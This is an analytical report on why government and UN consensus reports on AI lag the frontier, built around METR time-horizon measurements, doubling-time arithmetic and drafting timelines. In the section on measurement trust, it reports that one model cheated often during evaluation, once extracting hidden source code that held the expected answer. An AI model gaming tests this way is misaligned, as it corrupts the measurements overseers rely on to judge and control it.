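# Why Consensus-Drafted Government Reports Lag Frontier AI Capability

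## What consensus reports on AI are and who writes them

A consensus-drafted report is an assessment that a group writes for governments, in words that must be broadly acceptable to its authors, its reviewers or the bodies that clear it. Governments have relied on such reports for decades, on subjects including Soviet missiles and the climate. Since the end of 2023 they have also commissioned them on artificial intelligence, which suits the format badly because a large group needs months to agree on a text, and developers meanwhile bring out better systems. Officials therefore tend to read about AI that is weaker than what already exists. The capability lag is the difference between the AI capabilities a report describes and those of the best systems when someone reads it. A sentence that was accurate when written can still mislead a minister who reads it nine months later.

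### Why governments want them

A ministry could get an answer about AI sooner from its own analysts, an AI company or a trusted professor than from a committee, but it could hardly expect the other side in a negotiation to accept that answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a December 2011 briefing for the US Congress, has a Cold War example. Joint estimates of Soviet strategic forces gave American officials one agreed set of figures to use in planning their own forces and negotiating arms control treaties, when each department could otherwise have argued from its own count.

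People want common ground on AI between countries as well as within them. Few countries have laboratories that can examine the most advanced models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the United Nations' new panel makes its assessments available to all member states at the same time, so that poorer countries can join the discussion on more equal terms.

Governments also care a good deal about keeping some parties from controlling the text. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Nearly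 everyone agreed that large technology companies should not steer the work, and governments wanted the UN's own agencies to handle only logistics. Oweke argues that scientists lose credibility when governments interfere too much and lose their readers when governments have no role at all. Measures that strike this balance, such as balanced membership, outside review and formal sign-off, all take time, so the lag is hard to remove without giving up something governments asked for.

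### Five bodies and their mandates

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, official notice, 2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A team of over 30 wrote it, and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations. The second edition was narrowed to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, the part of the subject that changes fastest. This was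 partly to complement the UN's broader work.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Each year they must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. They may also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026 and published their first report, *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Their first thematic brief, announced in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*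 (2026), followed in September. Because Bengio leads both international efforts, they are less independent of each other than their separate mandates might suggest.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the American government and other sponsors through committees of volunteer experts. Their main product is the Consensus Study Report, which sets out what a committee has agreed on a defined question. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) defines these reports as representing the position of the Academies themselves. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, staff do not revise a past report even when the science has moved on, apart from rare minor corrections soon after publication, so new findings have to wait for a new study.

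National Intelligence Estimates are the most formal assessments of the US intelligence agencies. They are managed by the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence. The Council is still active, and the Director's office credits it with preparing the 2026 public threat assessment together with the agencies (ODNI, 2026). Unlike the other reports here, most estimates stay secret, and they can draw on evidence that no outside scholar has. Neither secrecy nor access to such evidence guarantees accuracy. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, on evidence that later proved deficient. This was an error of overstatement and had little to do with slowness.

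People designing AI panels usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind as a model. Its member governments commission large assessments of published climate research and endorse the results. When Britain set out the principles for the AI safety report, its *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* named the IPCC as an inspiration, and Oweke places the UN panel in the same institutional lineage. The processes differ mostly at the end, where governments have a far larger role in climate reports than in AI ones.

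### From mandate to publication

All five bodies follow roughly the same steps. First, somebody with authority sets the question. The General Assembly did this for the UN panel. Climate experts hold a scoping meeting to draft an outline, and governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. According to the National Academies' own account, reprinted by the US environment agency EPA (2016), staff and sponsors negotiate a "statement of task" and the study's length and cost before anyone picks a committee. A capability that nobody had in mind at that stage has no chapter planned for it. The Academies allow changes of scope for fast-moving technologies, but a substantive change needs internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor.

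The next step is choosing authors, which means weighing expertise against balanced representation. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the UN panel, and the Secretary-General had to consider discipline, region, gender and level of development when recommending a list. For climate reports, governments and observer organisations propose names and an elected bureau selects from them. The chair of the AI safety report appoints its writers directly, while countries nominate the advisers.

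The authors next gather evidence. Both AI bodies synthesise existing research and do not test models themselves, so their reports can be no newer than the studies available to them. Each report also has an evidence cut-off, after which its authors take in nothing new. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in the 2026 edition as work that appeared before December 2025. The rules on quality are looser than in some fields. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the original procedures, conceded that not every source would have passed peer review because the field was "developing at pace", and asked authors to cite only high-quality work. The IPCC also accepts government and industry reports, though it gives priority to peer-reviewed papers.

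Consensus reports go through repeated outside review and revision. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the most extensive process. Experts comment on a first draft of the whole report. The authors answer every comment in a second draft and write a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document most officials will read. Experts and governments review both, then the authors prepare final drafts and governments comment on the summary once more. Review editors check that the authors have taken every comment into account, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. The AI safety report has fewer stages. Subject specialists review early drafts, then a consolidated draft goes to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and the advisory panel. The National Academies keep reviewers anonymous to the committee and appoint a monitor to judge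 whether the committee has answered them adequately.

The five differ most in clearance, the formal approval of a text by officials or governing bodies before publication. According to the IPCC (2024), governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line in discussion with the scientists, and accept the long underlying report as a whole. *National Intelligence Estimates*, an archived guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, says an estimate goes through a meeting of agency representatives, a check on the reliability of its human sources and a final review before reaching a board of agency heads or their senior deputies. The National Academies release nothing, even to the sponsor, until their review office signs off. The AI bodies need less outside approval. Bengio's writing team had full discretion over its content, and the UN has no power to review or approve its panel's findings.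 Both still seek wide agreement among experts, some of whom governments nominated. But line-by-line bargaining between states, the usual complaint about climate reports, cannot explain why an AI report falls behind.

A report's shelf life is the period after publication in which it remains the current official statement. The UN panel's next annual report, for example, is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. Until then, the panel's latest full assessment will be the one from July 2026, and the gap between that text and the best AI systems will keep growing.

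### Terms for describing what AI can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A report's authors may therefore know every model on sale and still not know the most capable ones. A model is at the frontier only until better ones arrive. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in their table of current systems, and both were frontier models when they stopped adding evidence to the report.

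Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark allows a fair comparison between similar models, but once the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, it can no longer measure improvement, and a test hard enough for those systems is too hard to measure older ones. Bengio and colleagues describe another problem, an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and often seem to overstate its usefulness. A cautious author may therefore have a sound reason to discount a high score.

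The time horizon is meant to be a longer-lasting scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, which no single existing benchmark could do. Researchers record how long skilled workers take to complete a set of tasks, mostly under the same instructions the models will get. Models then try the tasks, and the researchers estimate how the chance of success varies with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which they expect the model to succeed half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because higher reliability is harder to reach.

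The horizon expresses the difficulty of a task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, the research organisation that maintains the measurements. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended, but a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR also thinks its human timings are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. This makes the models look somewhat more capable than they are. One of the method's main authors warned in METR (2026) that many readers overstate its precision. The horizon is still useful for measuring a lag, because models from different years can be measured in the same unit, so anybody can compare the model in a report with the model on the market.

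Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* makes this problem central to its message, warning that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The dilemma would exist even if officials knew exactly what current AI can do, because some harms take years to show. Capability lag adds a second delay, in learning what the systems can do, which results at least partly from how institutions work.

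Six causes can contribute to the lag. Drafting, review and clearance take time, and developers keep working in the meantime. Much of the cited research tested models that were already old when it was published. Many drafters cannot examine the newest systems, which developers may keep to themselves for months. Authors who need many colleagues and reviewers to agree may settle on a weaker claim than most of them would make alone. Some would rather risk saying too little than risk sounding alarmist. A team that starts from the previous edition may also change its wording and figures too little when new evidence arrives, which psychologists call anchoring.

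## How large the lag is and how to measure it

When someone reads a claim about AI in an official report, the claim's age has three parts. The first is the age of the evidence at the cut-off, which is already some weeks or months. The second is the time between the cut-off and publication. The third is the time since publication, which grows until the next edition comes out. Researchers and AI developers control the first part by deciding how soon results appear, drafters and reviewers control the second by deciding how long the text takes, and whoever commissions the series controls the third by deciding how long an edition has to last.

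Few reports print enough dates to separate the parts of the lag. In October 2025 the UK government published a Key Update, a short report between two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. In it, Bengio's team gave a best score of about 26% "as of August 2025" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 2,500 very hard questions from experts in more than 100 subjects. That score was about two months old at publication, but a reader cannot tell how much of the delay fell before the cut-off and how much after.

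### From days to a factor

An age in days means little until one knows how fast the systems improve. The time horizon is useful here because it has grown roughly exponentially, which means that it doubles in a roughly constant time. Suppose that the best models have a horizon of H on the date of the evidence, and that the horizon doubles every d days. After d days it will be 2H, after 2d days 4H, and after L days H × 2^(L/d). A report that still gives H therefore understates the frontier by a factor of

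2^(L/d)

where L is the whole age of the claim. If d is 131 days, a claim 131 days old is too low by a factor of two, and a claim 262 days old by a factor of four.

If the three parts of the age are a, b and c, then L = a + b + c, and the factor is 2^(a/d) × 2^(b/d) × 2^(c/d). A day saved in review therefore reduces the factor as much as a day saved by using fresher evidence or by publishing the next edition sooner.

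The formula holds only if the claim was right for the best models on the date of its evidence, growth has been fairly steady since, and the scale has no ceiling. A model that solves 60% of the problems in a test cannot double its score, so for percentages one can only report the old and new results side by side.

Estimates of the doubling time differ, even within one organisation's data. In a January update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The confidence interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days. METR published new measurements in November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that their doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

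For example, Bengio and colleagues date the evidence in the second edition of the safety report to before December 2025. The report came out on 3 February 2026, 64 days after the 1 December cutoff. A year after publication, that cutoff will be 429 days old.

| Doubling time | Factor at publication (64 days) | Factor one year later (429 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 1.6 | 28 |
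| 110 days (November 2026 update) | 1.5 | 15 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| 213 days (seven months) | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The last row uses seven months because people usually quote METR's long-run doubling time that way. The exact figure of 196 days would give 1.3 and 4.6. Because the doubling time is in an exponent, disagreement about it has little effect on publication day but a large effect a year later.

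All these factors are minimums because the calculation sets the first part of the age at zero, which assumes that Bengio's team had results for the best models on 30 November. If the evidence was already 90 days old by then, both factors in the 131-day row rise by another 60%. Most of the age, though, accumulates after publication. If the team had published on the cut-off date without any review, the factor a year later would still have been 6.9.

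One can check the formula against what happened next. When the report came out, the longest horizon METR had measured was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. By 5 December 2026 the evidence was 369 days old. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would have grown by a factor of about 7 in that time, to roughly 37 hours. Faisal writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks about a working week long. This close match is weak evidence, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and Faisal's figure is round and second-hand, but it suggests that the 131-day row is about right.

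### January 2025

A fair comparison between a report and the frontier uses only results that were public on the day the report came out. It also uses the same success rate for both and, where possible, the same kind of tester. Even then, it gives only a minimum estimate of the lag, because it leaves out models that developers have kept private.

Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published it in late January. In between, OpenAI announced early results for o3, a model it had yet to release. o3 scored well above any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests, and on some of these it beat many human experts. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front, but the chapters describe AI as it stood before those results.

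The text was at most 57 days old at publication, for which the formula gives a factor of about 1.35. That factor understates the advance made by o3, which did very well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. A doubling time is an average over many models, but the public sees progress in jumps, when companies make announcements, so a report published just after a jump will look much older than it is.

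Nobody could have expressed this lag in hours at the time, because METR first published time horizons in March 2025. It published its figure for o3, 94 minutes, in April. The October Key Update gives a horizon of 18 minutes for the leading model of the previous autumn. In January the only evidence on o3 was what OpenAI had chosen to share, and no public information covered its performance on real work. Caution about the announcement was therefore reasonable, although METR's later measurement supported what OpenAI had announced.

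### October 2025

Nine months later, the same series lagged much less on one measure than on another. The Key Update put the 50% time horizon of the best systems at over two hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had the longest horizon then public, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September was 2 hours 2 minutes. By that measure, the report had almost no lag when it appeared.

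The October figure was soon out of date. METR published results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November and Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, according to the dates on its page. Their horizons were 173 and 289 minutes, so the best public figure had more than doubled within about two months. METR then enlarged its set of tasks and measured GPT-5 again, which raised that model's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. By that later estimate, which was not available in October, even the October figure was much too low when it came out.

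The other claim was that top models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects that a model has to fix, up from about 40% in late 2024. But Aaron Staley, commenting on GPT-5's release in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), had already put the best score at 75%, up from about 64% when the forecast *AI 2027* came out that April. If both figures are right, "over 60%" was already accurate in the spring and didn't reflect the progress made by autumn.

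Some of that gap probably comes from who ran the tests. The Key Update takes its chart from Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests itself, while the 75% is most likely OpenAI's own result for GPT-5. Developers can choose the tools and settings that suit their model, so their scores tend to be higher. Readers of company announcements will therefore think a committee that prefers independent scores is further behind than it is. The committee may still be right to prefer independent scores, but it should name the tester. Otherwise, a reader who sees 60% in one place and 75% in another will attribute the whole difference to lag.

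The Key Update also gives reasons to discount both numbers. One analysis found that models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's text word for word, a sign that they had memorised some of the problems in training. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built to avoid this, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

### February 2026

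The second full edition has the sentence that looks most out of date. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The longest time horizon METR had published at the time was over five hours, so the report seems to have been wrong by a factor of more than ten on the day it came out.

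Most of that factor disappears once both figures have the same success rate. METR (2026), in a note that March on its statistical methods, gives the conversion. METR describes each model with two numbers: h, its 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any success rate p is then

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and only h remains. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the flatter the curve, the shorter it is. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo, which makes its β about 0.8. The two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5. With a doubling time of 131 days, progress takes over ten months to produce a factor of that size, so anyone who compares an 80% horizon in a report with a 50% horizon in the news will overestimate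 the lag by that much.

"Reliably" probably refers to METR's 80% scale. Fox, one of the report's core writers, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Half an hour is slightly more than GPT-5's 25 minutes from the previous August, so on this reading the figure was a few months old at most.

The report's sentence can also be read in a way that puts it further behind. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So, taken literally, GPT-5 could already "reliably complete some tasks" of around two hours in August 2025. The report's sentence is true on both readings, but a minister who wants to know how long a task an AI agent can take on would get two answers that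 differ by a factor of four or more.

The 50% scale allows a cleaner estimate of how far the frontier moved between cut-off and publication. The last result METR published before December was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By 3 February, the best result on the same set of tasks was 289 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. That is an increase by a factor of 1.7, where the formula gives 1.4. The intervals around both horizons (81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 110 to 1,268 for Claude Opus 4.5) are too wide for the difference between 1.7 and 1.4 to mean much. METR added GPT-5.2 to its page the day after the report came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 sixteen days after that.

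### July 2026

The lag of the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* is the hardest of the four to estimate. The report came out on 1 July 2026, but its charts end that spring, and it predicted that agents would "soon" do tasks that take days. In May, METR had published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Five days before the panel's report, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours by its standard method, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.

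With a working day of eight hours, 11.3 hours is nearly a day and a half. So if a 50% success rate is good enough, agents were already doing some tasks that take days when the panel wrote "soon". At an 80% success rate, they were much further from doing so. By November, less than five months later and well within the report's shelf life, the best models had reached about a working week at 50%, and "soon" was out of date by any ordinary reading.

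Nobody can work out how old "soon" is, because it gives no value to put into the formula. But unlike a number, it showed readers which way things were going.

### How far to trust the measurements

All these comparisons depend heavily on tests from one organisation, METR, and those tests have been running out of difficult tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the enlarged set by the end of February. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

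The estimates have become much less certain as a result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of well over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

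Cheating, as well as a shortage of tasks, made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 11.3-hour estimate counts every cheating attempt as a failure. Leaving those attempts out raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours. METR does not call any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. So by June 2026 the leading independent tester was relying partly on extrapolation to place a new model, much as a reader with the formula would.

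The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the time that people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also change.

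A factor of 2.3 in time horizon corresponds to about five months of progress, while the 64 days between the 2026 report's cut-off and its publication correspond to a factor of 1.4. Time horizons are therefore too imprecise to show that the report was out of date on the day it appeared, but they can show that it is out of date ten months later.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same improvement in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, although both are tenfold increases. The rise that Bengio and colleagues describe, from under 10 minutes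 to about half an hour, is mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range. The growth since then is above that range, where each doubling represents a larger improvement.

METR's current position is that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR has added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but the models do less well on others. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

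### Tests and real work

The weaker results on judgement matter for the lag because ministers mostly care about what AI can do in an office or a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal use. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR-style horizons are other people's estimates of what METR's test would show, based on models' scores on an Epoch AI index of overall capability. METR's slow human timings also lengthen its horizons, but neither the use of estimates nor the slow timings seems likely to explain a factor of 33 on its own.

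If Naam is roughly right, a benchmark figure that is a year out of date would be about ten times too low as a description of benchmark performance, but still about three times too high as a description of real research work at OpenAI. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A longer doubling time would also keep a report on practical usefulness accurate for longer.

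*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. This is a good reason not to infer lost jobs or automated laboratories directly from a benchmark lag. The argument is weaker for dangers that resemble a test with a checkable answer. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can see whether the attempt worked and try again, so benchmarks may be a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than workplace tasks are.

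### Were the reports wrong?

These reports got the direction right and told readers to expect rapid change. Bengio opened the October 2025 update by writing that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication, and the February 2026 edition lists a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as a plausible outcome, alongside a slowdown and continued progress at the current pace. None of the claims above was false when published, but they became too low afterwards. This differs from the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which was wrong from the start.

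Committees are responsible for only part of the lag. Cotra, who needed nobody's agreement, published a set of forecasts on 14 January 2026. Her median guess was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. By November, the best models had reached a working week, or about 40 hours. Even a well-informed person writing alone can fall behind within two months, so faster procedures would remove only some of the delay.

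Getting the direction right is not much help to an official who has to make a decision. The official also needs a level, a date and a rate of growth, which the reports sometimes supply without drawing attention to it. The October 2025 update has the 50% horizon rising from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling time of 133 days or less, almost exactly what METR found three months later. The February 2026 edition has the length of reliable tasks rising from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, which implies only that the doubling time was below about 230 days. METR finds that horizons at 50% and 80% grow at very similar rates, so the difference between the two doubling times comes mostly from rounding and loose wording. An official correcting the February report a year after publication would multiply its figures by 3.6 using the 230-day doubling time, but by more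 than nine using the October numbers.

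## Time spent in drafting, review and clearance

The UN panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch briefing. It came out 21 months after governments had agreed to create the panel. Most of that time went on settling the panel's terms and choosing its members, which did not make the evidence older because nobody had started collecting it. The text ages during the delay between the evidence cut-off and publication, so a long process does not necessarily mean a long lag, and a committee can speed up its work without shortening that delay.

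### How long each body takes

UN member states agreed on the panel in September 2024 and negotiated its terms for several months before the General Assembly adopted them on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN took nominations from 25 September to 31 October, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That meeting came 123 days after nominations closed, slightly longer than the 120 days the members then had to produce a report. The latest dated source in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is from 28 May, and Ressa said the report's numbers ran through May. Its newest evidence was therefore about a month old at release.

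The safety report's second edition took longer, about a year from start to publication. Bengio and colleagues planned it from February to July 2025 and published it 64 days after the evidence cut-off. The final stage took a similar time for the first edition, which the UK government published on 29 January 2025, 55 days after writing ended.

Climate reports take much longer. Governments agreed on the outline of the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change in September 2017 and approved its summary on 6 August 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted the schedule. The IPCC considered papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. Intelligence estimates can be far quicker. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, they typically take three to six months, but urgent ones, which included the flawed 2002 estimate,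 take two to three weeks.

The table also includes two studies from 2025: a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences and a set of AI ratings by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Report | Last evidence to release | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel, July 2026 | about 1 month | 309 days from the resolution, 120 of them after the first meeting |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | 64 days | about 12 months, including planning |
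| National Academies, March 2025 | not public | 9 months from the first committee meeting |
| OECD indicators, June 2025 | 6 to 7 months | about 5 years |
| IPCC physical science volume, August 2021 | 187 days (to approval) | nearly 4 years from the agreed outline |
| National Intelligence Estimate, routine | not public | 3 to 6 months |
| National Intelligence Estimate, urgent | not public | 2 to 3 weeks |

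One study cannot show what is typical of the National Academies, and many of their studies take well over a year.

The international AI safety report and the UN's AI panel already get from evidence to release in a third of the IPCC's time or less, so they have little to gain from speeding up this stage. If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days, the IPCC's wait of 187 days would make a report's figures too low by a factor of 2.7 on publication day, compared with 1.4 for the safety report's wait and about 1.2 for the UN panel's.

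The UN's long start-up was also largely a one-time delay. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years, so the panel can begin its next report without another search for members. It has until May 2027 for that report, about ten months instead of four. The panel could use the extra time for better checking or a later cut-off, but it could just as easily write a longer report.

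### Which steps have to wait for others

Project planners look for the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. A step can begin only when the slowest of the steps it depends on has finished. If step j takes t(j) days, it finishes at

F(j) = t(j) + max F(i)

where i runs over all the steps that j has to wait for. Time saved anywhere off the longest chain does not bring the end any closer.

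Much of the work on a consensus report has to happen in a fixed order. Somebody has to set the question before anyone can choose suitable authors. Reviewers need a draft to comment on, authors need those comments before they can respond, and officials cannot clear a text that is still changing.

Reviewing each chapter as soon as it is drafted can make a report more current, even when it doesn't bring publication forward. Suppose a report has three chapters that take 6, 8 and 10 weeks to draft, and each needs 4 weeks of review. If review starts only when the whole draft is ready, it ends in week 14. If each chapter goes out as soon as it is ready, the reviews end in weeks 10, 12 and 14, so the report still isn't finished until week 14. But comments on the first chapter arrive in week 10, which leaves four weeks to add newer evidence and have it checked.

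Both AI bodies already overlap some steps. Bengio's team gets specialists' comments before the full text is written, then sends one consolidated draft to all the later reviewers. The UN panel's co-chairs took questions from member states on 19 June, less than two weeks before the release. The panel has published its summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Waiting for the other four translations would have delayed the report for everyone, but officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish have only the summary in their language.

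Overlapping other stages would have greater drawbacks. UN staff could have collected studies and sketched an outline during the four months it took to choose the members. But the members would then have started from someone else's idea of what mattered, and governments had wanted the UN's agencies to handle only logistics.

Of the ways to overlap drafting and review, adding new results while reviewers read would do the most to keep evidence current. For example, authors could leave a table of test scores open until the last week and ask reviewers to check only the argument around it. But then no reviewer would see the newest figures, which outsiders have also had the least time to question. Bengio's note about o3, added in front of the finished chapters, was a compromise of this sort.

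The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before governments had settled the panel's terms, suggested that working groups report every six months and publish each report as a preliminary draft as soon as the group approved it. A final version would follow after consultation with the main expert committee, which would base its annual report on the working groups' reports. Governments would see the findings earlier, but some would act on claims that the consultation later removed. The UN General Assembly chose a single annual report instead.

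### What the time buys

Review is mainly meant to catch errors. Nine outside experts read the draft of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), and two more people made sure that the committee considered their comments. The nine did not see the final draft before its release, which left the last changes to the committee and the people overseeing it. It is hard to tell how much such a review improves a report, because the Academies keep the comments confidential. The IPCC publishes its review comments, so an outsider could count the mistakes that reviewers found in its climate reports.

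The UN panel's report shows some signs of hurried editing. Its reference list includes at least ten works twice, in one case in consecutive entries. These duplicates do not make any finding wrong, but they suggest that nobody had the day a copy-editor would have needed to remove them. A team that short of time might also have failed to notice that it had misread a study.

Time spent on consultation mostly serves to give a report legitimacy. Under the UK government procedures for the first safety report, the advisory panel was to meet at least twice and see a near-final version. If its members could not agree, the chair would decide. This limited how long a disagreement could delay the text, a limit that is missing when everyone must approve. The UN panel's members limited their negotiations by agreeing that no member had to endorse every point.

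Some checks concern law and security. The British procedures promised an open process except where government confidentiality or security classification prevented it. Intelligence officials have to protect their sources as well as judge them, and anyone writing a study of biological weapons has to consider whether the text could help someone build one. Reviewers can't easily hurry these checks, because a secret can't be withdrawn once it is published. They also can't easily do them early, because they need to see the exact wording.

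### Summits and fixed dates

When the General Assembly set up the UN panel, governments had already scheduled the meeting that would receive its first report. Down To Earth's *UNGA launches two new initiatives to strengthen global cooperation on AI governance* places that meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and nobody had yet applied to join the panel. The members therefore had only the time between their appointment and the meeting to produce the report. A slower search for members would have shortened that time, and the report would probably still have come out in the first days of July.

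The safety report's release dates have also tracked the AI summits. The interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Britain had planned to publish the full report in the last quarter of 2024, and it came out four weeks late but in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. The second edition came out in the same month as the summit in India, where Britain planned to showcase it.

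With a fixed date, the critical path needs one more term. If the work could be finished at time F and the summit is at time D, then

release = max(F, D)

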